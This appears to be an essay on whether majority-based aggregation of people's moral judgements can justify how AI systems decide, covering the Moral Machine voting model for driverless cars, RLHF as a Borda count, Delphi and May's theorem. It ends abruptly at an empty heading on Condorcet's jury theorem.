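# Democracy as a model for combining moral judgements, and the limits of majority rule

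## The argument that democracy is imperfect but works

Engineers who build automated systems sometimes have to settle a moral question before it arises. The standard example is a driverless car whose brakes fail. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a car that can either hit a wall, which would kill its three passengers, one of them a young girl, or turn aside and run over a male athlete who is crossing against the light with his dog. The car has no time to consult anyone, so someone must decide in advance what it should do.

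They propose that designers collect people's answers to many dilemmas of this kind, build a statistical model of those answers, and have the car pick the outcome the public would find least bad. Ariel Procaccia, one of the computer scientists behind the proposal, responded to the worry that the public may be wrong in an October 2017 interview for The Outline's *What would the average human do?* He said that democracy has its flaws and people make decisions that others disagree with, but "overall democracy works". This is the democracy argument, which holds that majority-based moral decisions in AI are justified because democracy is also imperfect and still works.

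The argument also applies to chatbots. AI companies train them by asking people which of two answers is better and training the model to favour the preferred ones, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People disagree about which answers are better, and Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, ask whose judgements should count and how developers should combine them.

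### Terms, and a small example

A moral judgement is a person's view of what is right or permissible, while a preference is what the person wants. The two can differ even for this car. Iyad Rahwan, who worked with Procaccia, had found earlier that most people approve of cars that sacrifice their occupants to save others, but that the same people would rather not ride in one. A designer who asks "what should the car do?" will therefore collect different data from one who asks "which car would you buy?". Much of the technical literature uses "preference" for both judgements and preferences.

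A respondent is a person whose moral judgements designers collect for use in an AI system. To reach one decision from many respondents, the designers need an aggregation rule, which is a fixed procedure that combines individual rankings or judgements into a collective one. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules. Its modern form dates from the economist Kenneth Arrow's work in the early 1950s.

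Suppose 100 people are asked whether a car should hit a barrier, endangering its passengers, or stay on course, endangering a pedestrian. Fifty-two choose hitting the barrier and 48 choose staying on course. Under majority rule, the option with more than half the votes wins, so the car hits the barrier.

Now an engineer notices that there is a barrier on each side of the road and lists them as separate options. Nobody much minds which barrier the car hits, so the 52 votes for hitting a barrier split evenly, giving 26 for the left barrier, 26 for the right and 48 for staying on course. No option has a majority any more. Plurality rule picks the option with the most first-place votes, even if that is less than half, so the car stays on course. No respondent has changed their mind, and 52 of the 100 rank that outcome last.

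The numbers come from Conitzer and colleagues, whose example is a group choosing between an Indian restaurant and a Chinese restaurant with two floors. They add that near-duplicate options may be quite common when the options are a chatbot's possible answers. "Do what most people judge right" is therefore incomplete until someone has specified both the list of options and the rule for combining judgements.

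### The premises

Procaccia gave the argument in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. No moral theory commands enough agreement for engineers to program it in.
2. Societies that contain the same disagreement settle it by voting.
3. Voting is flawed, but it works well enough to be justified.
4. Acting on the majority of collected moral judgements is relevantly like voting.
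5. So acting on the majority of collected moral judgements is justified too, despite its flaws.

Noothigattu and colleagues start from the first premise. They write that the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions is that nobody has a formal statement of the true ethical principles, which philosophers have debated for centuries. They conclude that a machine can do without one if it aggregates people's opinions instead. They would use this vote only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not dictate an answer.

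Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reconstruct the argument that leads from disagreement to voting. If designers knew which rule was right, they could justify the car's behaviour to anyone by showing that the rule is correct. But reasonable people disagree about which reasons matter, how much they matter, and whether there is a single right answer, so designers cannot justify it this way. Voting offers a substitute justification, which is that everyone the rule affects had a say in it.

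That makes the move from premise 1 to premise 2 intelligible, but it does not make it compulsory. As Steingrüber and Baum point out, philosophers have developed decision rules for exactly this kind of uncertainty. One of them, "maximise expected choiceworthiness", gives each moral theory a weight according to how credible it is, scores every option under every theory, and picks the option with the highest weighted total. Engineers who accept premise 1 cannot program in a single theory as if it were settled. They could still program in a weighted mixture, without polling anyone. (The weights and the rule itself need defending, of course, and people will disagree about those as well.)

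Premise 3 is Procaccia's own, and it can be used to answer an objection raised in the same article. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, objected that crowdsourcing makes an AI system ethical or unethical only "in the same way that large numbers of people are ethical or unethical". A defender of the democracy argument can accept this and reply that it is equally true of electorates, which we do not abolish for that reason. The reply is fair, but it shows only that fallibility alone does not disqualify a method. It leaves open whether crowdsourcing has whatever makes up for the fallibility of voters in a democracy.

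Procaccia called the system a proof of concept, said it was not ready for deployment, and claimed only that it showed democracy "can help" with ethical decisions in AI. He added that whether the work looked promising depends on whether one thinks democracy is the right way to approach the problem.

Most of the difficulty is with premise 4, which has less support than one might expect. Conitzer and colleagues expect that bringing in a broad range of people and combining their input in a principled way will make the system fairer, the feedback more accurate, and acceptance wider. But their claim about accuracy concerns questions of truthfulness and is based on research about voting to settle facts. They do not extend it to moral questions. They also do not assume that the rules of elections carry over. In an election, every vote counts the same, so swapping two voters' ballots must leave the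 result unchanged, but a developer might have reason to give experienced evaluators more weight. Whether democratic norms apply in an AI context at all is, in their words, "an important question for discussion".

The Moral Machine website collected the public's answers about driverless cars. In a later article for Behavioral Scientist, *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the team behind it rejects the idea that whatever is popular is right, and says that engineers should not code the answers directly into vehicles. The team wants policymakers to treat the results as one source of information about public opinion. On that view premise 4 is unnecessary, since nobody treats the poll as a vote.

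More recent advocates of democratic methods tend to keep the comparison with democracy but drop the simple headcount. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), which favours moving control from developers to a representative public, asks for voting rules that protect minority viewpoints better than plurality rule does. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to keep AI systems in step with changing public values, but it also warns that whoever picks the jury, the questions and the voting rule is already making moral choices, and that the appearance of democratic legitimacy could hide an unrepresentative result. Steingrüber and Baum argue that a voting procedure cannot supply its own justification, because every such procedure rests on moral assumptions, such as that votes should be equal, which some of the people it binds may reasonably reject.

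### Churchill's comparison

Winston Churchill made the best-known statement of premise 3. On 11 November 1947, as Leader of the Opposition, he spoke in the House of Commons against a bill to cut the House of Lords' power to delay legislation from two years to one. According to the official record, UK Parliament's *Parliament Bill*, he said that no one pretends democracy is perfect or all-wise. He then called it "the worst form of Government except all those other forms that have been tried", prefacing the line with "it has been said". According to Langworth, in *Churchill's "Democracy is the Worst Form of Government…"*, he was quoting an unknown predecessor.

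The remark is that democracy is better than the other forms of government people have tried. Someone can agree with it and still think that a popular vote is a bad way to settle many particular questions. A country that accepts it can, for example, leave criminal verdicts to courts.

For driverless cars, the alternatives are different. The manufacturer or a legislature could choose the rule, or the owner could choose it with the "ethical knob" that one group of European researchers has proposed. A government could also appoint experts, as Germany did. Germany's 2017 guidelines forbid cars to decide whom to protect by age, gender or disability, which would rule out the system that Procaccia and his colleagues built. Moral Machine users largely approved of sparing children at the expense of the elderly. The poll and a democratic state's commission therefore gave opposite answers to the same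 question, and Churchill's remark doesn't help us choose between them. To apply his comparative argument here, one would have to show that a majority of respondents does better than these alternatives, not just better than a dictatorship.

In the rest of the speech, Churchill told the government that democracy does not mean "We have got our majority, never mind how". He praised divided power and checks on the government of the day, and wanted the law to follow the "settled, persistent will" of the people rather than their "spasmodic emotions". He had a partisan interest in saying so, since his party was defending the House of Lords. Still, he was defending democracy as a set of institutions that slow majorities down, and an online poll of snap reactions to car crashes has no such institutions.

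### Three meanings of "works"

"Overall democracy works" can mean that democracies tend to decide correctly, that they treat people fairly, or that they keep the peace. The argument has to use the same meaning in premise 3 and in the conclusion. If democracy works in the sense that it prevents civil wars, it doesn't follow that a car which follows the majority will make the right choice.

To show that voting works in the sense of producing correct decisions, one needs a standard of correctness independent of the vote and some reason to think that majorities tend to meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* gives the classic reason, the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century theorem that if voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, vote sincerely, and decide independently, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. Noothigattu and colleagues quote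 a similar claim about machines, that aggregation can yield a morally better system than any single person because idiosyncratic mistakes are "washed out". This is plausible for mistakes that differ between respondents, but aggregation does not remove a prejudice that most of them share.

This reading is also in tension with premise 1. The argument began from the fact that nobody can establish which moral theory is true, and it now relies on majorities tending to find the moral truth. The two claims are consistent, because people might judge particular cases well without being able to state a theory, much as they speak grammatically without knowing the rules. But the argument then needs evidence that people do judge well, and it is hard to say what would count as such evidence when the correct answers are in dispute. *Metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy* raises this problem for political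 theorists, who often say that democracy reaches correct decisions but say little about what "correct" means. According to the paper, making the majority's verdict correct by definition would not solve the problem, because voters could not then be expected to be both competent and sincere, as Condorcet's theorem requires.

Democracy can be fair without such a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Peter Singer and Jeremy Waldron the view that when people insist on incompatible ways of arranging their common life, each is in effect claiming to be dictator. On this view, giving everyone an equal say is a compromise between those claims, and it can be fair even when the outcome is a mistake. *Position* (2026), on the critics' side, also distinguishes the legitimacy of a procedure from the quality of its outcomes, and notes that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms.

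The evidence for fairness therefore concerns the procedure: who could take part, whether their answers counted equally, and whether the people bound by the result were among those asked. The Moral Machine does badly on this test. Its users were people who came across the website and chose to play, but self-driving cars endanger everyone who crosses a road. *Position* similarly complains that, for chatbots, "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whichever people the developer could afford to reach. Better sampling would answer part of this objection, but it would not show that the resulting judgements are correct.

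An election works, in the sense of keeping the peace, if the defeated side obeys the new government and pursues its aims by lawful means. We can check this against the record of actual democracies. The wider acceptance that Conitzer and colleagues hope for is the same kind of success. To test for it in the case of the car, researchers would have to tell people how the designers chose its rule, then see whether those who disagree with the rule put up with it, both as passengers and as pedestrians. Even a very high rate of acceptance would not settle whether the car's choices about whom to hit were morally right.

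## How AI systems combine many people's moral judgements

According to Premise 4, acting on the majority of collected moral judgements is relevantly like voting. Whether this is true depends partly on how a system combines the judgements, and several well-known systems do not use a majority vote. Noothigattu and colleagues describe their method in the most detail.

### From answers to weights

Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website built to study how people judge these dilemmas, not to program cars. In each session, a user judges 13 dilemmas in which a car's brakes have failed, choosing which of two groups the car should sacrifice. The dataset holds 18,254,285 of these choices from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

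The researchers describe each outcome with a list of 23 numbers, written $x$. Twenty count the characters of each type, such as men, pregnant women, female doctors and dogs. The other three give the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

Next, the researchers fit a list of 23 weights, $\beta_i$, to the answers of each voter $i$. The voter's score for an outcome with features $x$ is $\beta_i \cdot x$, the sum of each feature times its weight. Suppose a voter's weights are −2 for each child killed and −1 for each adult. That voter scores the death of a child and an adult at −3 and the death of two adults at −2, so they will tend to choose the death of two adults.

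They will only tend to, because people are not perfectly consistent. The model therefore adds random noise to each score, and the chance that voter $i$ prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $z$ is

$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - z)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two scores are equal, the voter is as likely to choose one as the other. A gap of 1 gives an 84% chance of choosing the higher-scoring outcome, and a gap of 2 gives 98%. To fit the weights, the researchers look for the values that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

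A car with failed brakes has no time to consult 1.3 million models, so the researchers combine them beforehand by taking the average:

$$\bar{\beta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i.$$

When the dilemma arises, the car computes $\bar{\beta} \cdot x$ for each available outcome and chooses the one with the highest score, without counting any votes. The researchers would have preferred a summary that reproduced the whole spread of rankings among the voters, but they found no straightforward way to compute one. Instead, they used the averaged weights, which match the voters' average scores.

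The list of features limits what respondents can express. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that people may object to a car taking gender or profession into account at all, and that the list leaves out probabilities and degrees of harm. The first objection is hard to accommodate. Suppose nine voters in ten think a victim's sex should not matter, and one in ten consistently saves women. The model gives the nine a weight of zero for sex and the tenth a positive weight for saving women, so the average is small but positive. If two groups differ only in sex, the car will then always save the women. The nine judged that cars should not choose on this basis, but the model can only record that judgement as indifference.

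### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues report 98.2% accuracy when the car has two options and 95.1% when it has ten. Accuracy here means agreement with a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it and picks the option with the most points.

In an example adapted from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three people rank A first, B second and C third, while two people rank B first, C second and A third. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for each third place, so A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. B wins, even though three of the five people prefer A to both B and C.

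To test the car's averaged weights, the researchers repeatedly drew a voter at random, used that voter's fitted model to generate a ranking of the available outcomes, and ran a Borda count on the rankings. They checked how often the averaged weights gave the same winner across 3,000 test dilemmas.

The high figures show that averaging loses little compared with a Borda count over the fitted models. Both methods use the same fitted weights, so the test cannot show whether those weights misrepresent the voters. The researchers acknowledge that they could not check the system against the voters' collective verdict on a new dilemma, because nobody knows what that verdict would be. The test also does not measure whether the car's choice is morally right.

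Simulations provide some separate evidence on how well the fitted models represent voters. The researchers invented 20 voters with known weights, gave each outcome ten features, and compared the collective winner under those true weights with the winner under weights learned from the voters' answers. The two winners matched 84.3% of the time when each voter had answered 30 questions, and 92.4% of the time with 100 questions. With 20 features and 30 questions, they matched only 74.6% of the time. Real Moral Machine users answered about 14 questions on 23 features.

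Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 answers may be too few to model any one person accurately, but they expect much of the noise to cancel out across voters. This is reasonable for random errors, and the simulations support it, with the 84.3% rising to 89.3% when the number of voters increased from 20 to 40. More answers per person would also help. Some of the same researchers worked on a system for allocating food donations in Pittsburgh, where many of the few dozen voters answered as many as 100 questions. The fitted models predicted people's choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

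### Why the voting rules agree

Voting rules can give different winners from the same rankings, as the example of the five people above shows, but Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the designers of their system don't have to choose a rule and defend it. In their system, the option with the highest averaged score wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never turns a winner into a loser because some voters moved it up their rankings. Plurality rule, the Borda count and many other familiar rules meet these conditions.

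The proof relies on the averaged model, in which each option has a single score and the noise is independent and of the same size for every option. If A's score is higher than B's, the model implies that any ranking that places A above B is at least as common among the voters as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. For example, the order A, B, C is at least as common as B, A, C, and the order A, C, B is at least as common as B, C, A. There is then no reason for a voting rule to rank B above A.

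The five people in the example are not distributed like this, and no choice of averaged weights can produce their mix of rankings. Three of them rank the options A, B, C and nobody ranks them B, A, C, which favours A. But two of them rank the options B, C, A and nobody ranks them A, C, B, which favours B. Majority rule and the Borda count weigh these facts differently, so majority rule favours A and the Borda count favours B.

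The voting rules therefore agree because the designers average the voters first. Averaging replaces 1.3 million people with copies of one imaginary person who makes random errors, which leaves no systematic disagreement for the rules to resolve. Noothigattu and colleagues think that summarising the voters as a mixture of several models could be more accurate, but the theorem would no longer apply, and the designers would have to choose a voting rule.

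Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extend the theorem to other definitions of when one option is collectively better than another. If "better" means that a majority prefers it, their result requires the majority preferences to form a consistent ordering. Without that restriction, majorities may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and then no rule can reliably exclude options that lose to others by majority. They see the agreement between rules as useful to designers, who can defend a decision by citing the merits of every rule that supports it. That defence is fair if the model describes the voters correctly, but otherwise the rules might have disagreed when applied to the voters' real preferences.

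### An average is not a majority

Suppose two voters favour outcome X over outcome Y by 1 point each, and a third favours Y over X by 5. X wins a majority vote, two to one. But X's average lead over Y is (1 + 1 − 5)/3 = −1, so the car, which decides by the average, picks Y.

The accuracy test would count this case as an error. With only two options, a Borda count is the same as a majority vote, here among simulated answers. The first two voters choose X 84% of the time and the third almost never does, so X wins with about 56% of the simulated votes. The 98.2% figure suggests that cases like this were rare in the two-option tests. That should reassure someone who wants the car to follow the majority, but the method does not guarantee that such cases would be rare with other voters or dilemmas.

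The model doesn't measure how much anyone cares, so the average can't be defended on the grounds that the third voter cares more. Since the amount of noise is fixed, a gap of 5 means only that this voter chooses Y very predictably. Someone who always saves the larger group gets large weights even if they regard the matter as minor. Weights are small for someone who wavers, even if they waver because they think a great deal is at stake.

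Having so few answers per person makes this worse. If a set of weights fits all of a voter's answers, doubling every weight fits them even better, because the model predicts the same answers with more confidence. The answers alone do not determine how large the voter's weights should be, yet larger weights give the voter more influence on the average. In an election, by contrast, every ballot counts equally, however sure the voter is.

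Noothigattu and colleagues make a related criticism of a system for ranking kidney patients that Freedman and colleagues developed at about the same time. They point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, helping the young patient isn't necessarily worth nine times as much to society. A similar caution applies to their own step of adding up voters' scores, because those scores also come from how often people choose one option over another.

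### Majority labels and Delphi

Developers can also settle disagreements before training begins. They have several people judge the same item and keep the most common answer as its label. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), many prominent projects do this with comparisons of chatbot answers and disregard the size of the majority as noise. This makes the dataset cleaner, but a 51–49 split and a unanimous verdict produce the same label.

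Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, gave short moral verdicts on actions that users described. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper that introduced Delphi, describes its training data as 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, taken from existing datasets on social norms, everyday morality, moral stories and social bias. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, had supplied the judgements, and the researchers kept them as they were, without holding a vote of their own.

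Training introduces something like a vote after the judgements have been collected. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the Delphi paper, describes the data as pairs, each containing a situation and an annotator's written judgement of it. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. If this goes well, the model's probabilities for a given situation will resemble the shares that a poll of the annotators would produce. A model that then gives the most probable judgement is, in effect, applying plurality rule to that hypothetical poll.

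The response concludes that one cannot reasonably expect such a model to do more than mimic the population behind its data, and that naming it after an oracle suggests otherwise. A defender of the democracy argument can accept this limit, because they want the system to mimic a population, though presumably one more representative than crowdworkers.

Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports how Delphi rated spending on Christmas presents for one's own children. It rated 15 dollars as reasonable, 15,000 and 15 million dollars as okay, and 15 billion dollars as wasteful. Visitors also easily elicited racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements from it. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to accept terms before asking anything.

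Some of these verdicts may reflect what crowdworkers thought. Others are probably mistakes the model made when extending their judgements to new cases. I doubt that a majority of any group of crowdworkers would have approved of spending 15 million dollars on Christmas presents.

Democracy's imperfections may excuse bad judgements by respondents, but not bad predictions of those judgements. Even a terrible election result comes from votes that people cast, whereas Delphi's answer to a new question and the Moral Machine car's choice in a new dilemma are predictions of how people would vote.

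In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the latest published version of the work, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) point out that millions of people already use chatbots and similar systems to help them make decisions. Those systems, too, learn from pooled human judgements.

### RLHF as a vote

In RLHF, developers first use annotators' comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The standard reward model assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring answer $y$ to answer $z$ is

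$$P(y \succ z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}.$$

This formula closely resembles the one for Moral Machine voters, but it uses one set of scores for everybody, whereas Noothigattu and colleagues start with a separate model of each person. It models any disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared opinion.

Halpern and colleagues prove that fitting this formula to pooled comparisons ranks the answers by Borda count. At the best fit, an answer's average predicted chance of beating each of the others must equal its actual average win rate, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the answers with the highest actual win rates get the highest scores. An answer's average win rate is its Borda count on a different scale. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give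 each answer any score, neither of which holds exactly in practice.

Suppose the five people from the earlier example are annotators who each compare every pair of three possible answers to a moral question, A, B and C. The best-fitting scores are then about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
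| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

No three scores can reproduce all three percentages in the middle column, so the fitted scores can only approximate them. The resulting reward model predicts that most annotators will prefer B to A, although most prefer A.

Later training can magnify this error. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the standard setup multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. Mild training multiplies the ratio of B's probability to A's by about 1.4, and training ten times as strong multiplies it by about 21.

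Answer C changes the winner even though no annotator ranks it first. Without it, A would beat B by three votes to two. All five annotators rank C immediately below B, so C could be a slightly worse paraphrase of B. A duplicate can therefore make an option win under the Borda count, whereas in the earlier example of the two barriers, listing an option twice made it lose under plurality rule.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* treats B's victory as counterintuitive and probably a poor reflection of what the group wants. One argument for B is that nobody ranks it last, whereas two of the five people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower majority support, and they note the classic complaint that this rewards blandness. Someone who values compromise may well prefer the Borda count to majority rule.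 But RLHF does not follow majority rule, so a developer's appeal to majority rule does not justify it.

The mismatch also occurs beyond this example. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, as A does here. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that fully optimised RLHF can produce a different answer even when a Condorcet winner exists. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that reward models can contradict majority preferences even when every pair of options is compared the same number of times. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) add that designers end up with a Borda count even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

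### When RLHF follows the majority

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, find that the conflict disappears if exactly one annotator labels each pair of answers, which they assume because collecting judgements costs money. Every comparison then has a result of 100% or 0%, and an answer's Borda count is just the number of other answers it beats, so an answer that beats all the others must come first. Xiao and colleagues conclude that RLHF then picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and they offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice.

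The theorem is correct, but "majority" in it means the majority of the people who labelled a given pair, which may be just one person. Suppose the developers pick one of the five annotators at random, independently, for each of the three comparisons. A beats both B and C with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. B comes first whenever the annotator for the A–B pair prefers it, which is 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases the labels form a cycle, and all three answers get the same score. So A is less likely to come first than B, even though a majority of the five prefer A to each alternative. RLHF reflects the labels accurately in each case, but the labels are a tiny sample of the group's opinions.

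Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority preferences "largely incidental", a side effect of saving money on annotators. They recommend that developers who can afford several annotators per pair take a majority vote on each pair, then train on the results. The reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the example, A wins both of its contests and comes first. Halpern and colleagues say many prominent projects use majority votes on each pair in this way, so some chatbots may follow majority preferences more closely than the Borda result suggests.

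Reward models can pool different people's judgements on similar pairs of answers, even if only one person labels each pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies models that convert each prompt and answer into a list of numbers and compute the score from that list. Two answers to a prompt with the same list must get the same score, so the model in effect averages the comparisons of all pairs it represents in the same way. When those comparisons come from different people, the condition that Xiao and colleagues rely on fails. A more detailed representation reduces this pooling, but it also exposes more cycles that no single set of scores can fit. In experiments on real preference data, Dong and colleagues often found the best fit at an intermediate level of detail.

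### Ratings and written rules

Developers also shape their models with documents that state how a model should behave. In Constitutional AI, for example, the developer writes a list of principles, and an AI model uses them to compare answers, which human annotators would otherwise do. The comparison with voting is weaker for the parts of a chatbot's moral behaviour that come from such a document.

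It is hard to say how much human ratings and written documents each contribute to current models' moral judgements. In 2025, Xiao and colleagues described RLHF as the dominant approach, and in June 2026 Halpern and colleagues still treated human comparisons as the typical data for reward models, but these descriptions don't measure the contribution of each source. A chatbot's behaviour doesn't reveal it either. If a chatbot declines to help someone deceive a relative, annotators may have preferred such answers, a written principle may have required it, or the annotators may have been following written instructions.

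Halpern and colleagues suggest that Constitutional AI raises the same problem at the level of principles, since a constitution is itself the product of combining people's preferences about principles, and someone still has to use discretion when the principles conflict. They are right about the discretion, but whether a constitution combines many people's preferences depends on who wrote it. If a company's employees agreed on the text among themselves, it contains the judgements of a small, unelected group. The democracy argument can support such a constitution only if the public had some real part in writing or approving it.

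## The case for majority rule when there are two options

With only two options, plurality rule, the Borda count and majority rule all pick the same winner, so designers who hold a vote do not have to choose between them. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule that treats voters equally, treats options equally and responds to every change of vote. This supports the democracy argument if democracy works by being fair. If it works by deciding correctly, the relevant support is Condorcet's 1785 proof that a large enough majority is almost certain to be right if the voters meet certain conditions.

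### May's theorem

Suppose five people are deciding whether a car with failed brakes should swerve or stay on course. Each person votes for one option or abstains. For every combination of votes, a rule gives one of three results: swerve, stay or a tie. May's theorem concerns rules that meet three conditions:

- Anonymity: if two people exchange votes, the result stays the same. Nobody's vote counts for more than anyone else's.
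- Neutrality: if everyone who voted to swerve votes to stay instead, and vice versa, the result reverses too. (A tie remains a tie.) Neither option has a head start.
- Positive responsiveness: if swerving was winning or tied, and one person changes their vote in its favour, swerving wins. The same goes for staying. A single vote is therefore enough to break a tie.

Only majority rule satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. If two people vote to swerve, two vote to stay and one abstains, the result must be a tie. If all four voters switched sides, each option would still have two votes. Anonymity means the result depends only on these numbers, so it could not change, but neutrality means it would have to reverse. Only a tie meets both requirements. If the fifth person then votes to swerve, positive responsiveness means that swerving wins 3–2. The same reasoning applies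 to other votes. For example, a 1–1 vote with three abstentions must be a tie, so swerving wins 4–1 if the three abstainers then vote for it.

Every other rule breaks at least one condition. A rule that lets one person decide for everyone breaks anonymity. A rule that requires four votes out of five to choose swerving breaks neutrality, and a rule that always declares a tie breaks positive responsiveness.

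This makes it hard to complain that a majority vote was unfair. Suppose 52 people out of 100 want the car to hit a barrier and 48 want it to stay on course. Anyone who thinks the 48 should prevail has to favour some voters, favour one of the options, or accept that votes for an option may not help it, and must justify that to the 52. The argument doesn't depend on which option is morally right, so people can use it even if they accept premise 1, that no moral theory has enough agreement.

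May's theorem covers voting rules that depend only on which of two options each person prefers. It applies to a majority vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, but not to the car that Noothigattu and colleagues designed. The car averages voters' weights, so one voter with large weights can outweigh two with small ones.

### Harming and refraining

Neutrality is plausible when the options are morally alike, such as hitting the left barrier or the right one, but less so when one option harms somebody who would otherwise be safe. Suppose a car can save its passenger from injury only by steering onto the pavement and hitting a bystander. Many people believe that harming someone needs a stronger justification than failing to prevent a harm. On their view, a 51–49 vote might be enough to keep the car off the pavement but not enough to steer it there. Similarly, in most common-law courts,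 a jury that splits seven to five for guilt does not convict.

The Moral Machine car's decisions cannot reflect this view, because none of the 23 features in its model records whether the car has to swerve to kill someone.

A supermajority rule satisfies anonymity but not neutrality. It requires one option to win a larger share of the vote, such as two-thirds, and otherwise selects a default. If hitting the bystander requires two-thirds of the vote, the car stays on the road even if 60 of 100 voters favour hitting the bystander.

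A defender of neutrality can reply that voters have already considered the difference between harming and refraining. If 60 people have thought about it and still want the car to hit the bystander, a supermajority rule counts the same consideration twice. It also builds one contested moral view into the procedure, which voting was meant to avoid.

Someone must also choose the default, and whoever does so makes part of the moral decision before anyone votes. Staying on course looks like the natural default for a car, but if it kills three passengers, a two-thirds rule allows 34 people out of 100 to impose that outcome. For a chatbot, the natural default might be to decline to answer, which is harmless if the user wanted help with a prank, but not if they needed to know which medicines are dangerous together.

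### When some voters bear the harm

Suppose 60 people usually travel by car and 40 usually walk, and they vote on whether cars should protect passengers at the expense of pedestrians. The 60 vote yes and the 40 vote no. Any anonymous rule would give the same result if 60 pedestrians had voted yes and 40 drivers had voted no, even though the majority would then be accepting a risk to themselves instead of imposing it on others.

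One defence of anonymity is that people move between the affected groups. Most drivers are also pedestrians, so over many years a general rule exposes them to both risks. This defence is weaker for people who cannot afford a car. Another defence is that respondents are supposed to report moral judgements, and pedestrians are not especially likely to be right about morality. That is true, but people's interests can influence their moral judgements, and an anonymous rule cannot correct for this when one side has more people.

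Giving extra votes to the people at risk would also require the designers to decide who is at risk and how much extra weight they deserve, and the losers would have an obvious reason to dispute those decisions. It may be easier to give everyone an equal vote and ask a different question.

### Asking whether each option is acceptable

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how a society could decide which options to permit, a problem it calls collective consent. Each person scores the options and says which are acceptable. The outcome is a list of permitted options, which may contain every option or none.

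Suppose 52 people out of 100 prefer swerving to staying on course, but only 35 find swerving acceptable and only 30 find staying on course acceptable. Swerving would win a majority vote, but a rule that permits an option only if at least half the people accept it would permit neither. This result is useful because the designers might then look for a third option, such as a lower speed limit in places where the dilemma could arise.

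This is a threshold rule, which permits every option that a fixed share of people accept. Dong and colleagues prove that threshold rules are the only ones that judge each option without regard to the others, treat voters alike, treat two options alike if each person gives both the same score, and never stop permitting an option because one more person accepts it.

A threshold rule does not distinguish scattered objections from those of a group whose members all consider the option one of the worst. The researchers therefore also consider letting groups block options. In the basic version, a group can block an option if none of its members accepts it and each member prefers enough of the other options to it. For a group containing 30% of the voters, "enough" means more than 70% of all the options. With ten options, such a group can block its two worst if its members agree.

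With only two options, however, this gives minorities no protection. A group that wants to block one option can prefer only the other to it, which is 50% of the options, so it needs more than half the voters to succeed.

The version that the researchers recommend gives minorities more power. With two options, people who object to one and prefer the other can block the one they object to if they number more than half of those who accept it. If 36 people object to swerving and 64 accept it, the 36 can block it, because half of 64 is 32. If all the objectors prefer the other option, this amounts to requiring two-thirds acceptance. Nobody has to name a default, because both options face the same test.

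The disadvantage of a consent test is that both options can fail it. The researchers treat consent as a first stage that removes indefensible options before the final choice. If neither option passes, a chatbot can decline to answer, but a car whose brakes have failed must still take one of the two paths.

In one of the several datasets the paper tests, annotators ranked four AI-generated answers to ethical prompts and could flag any answer as unacceptable. For 175 of the 319 prompts, at least one answer received no flags. A developer could use such an answer without overruling anyone's objection, although annotators did not have to flag answers, so silence may not always have meant acceptance. For 50 prompts, the rule that half the people must accept an answer permitted one that a minority could have blocked under the basic version.

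The same thing happened in 37 of 60 tests based on a survey about who should receive kidneys, and in none of 60 based on the Moral Machine. These results are harder to interpret because the researchers inferred what people would accept from models of their preferences. Someone who would rather save a doctor than a criminal may not find it acceptable to choose between them on that basis.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

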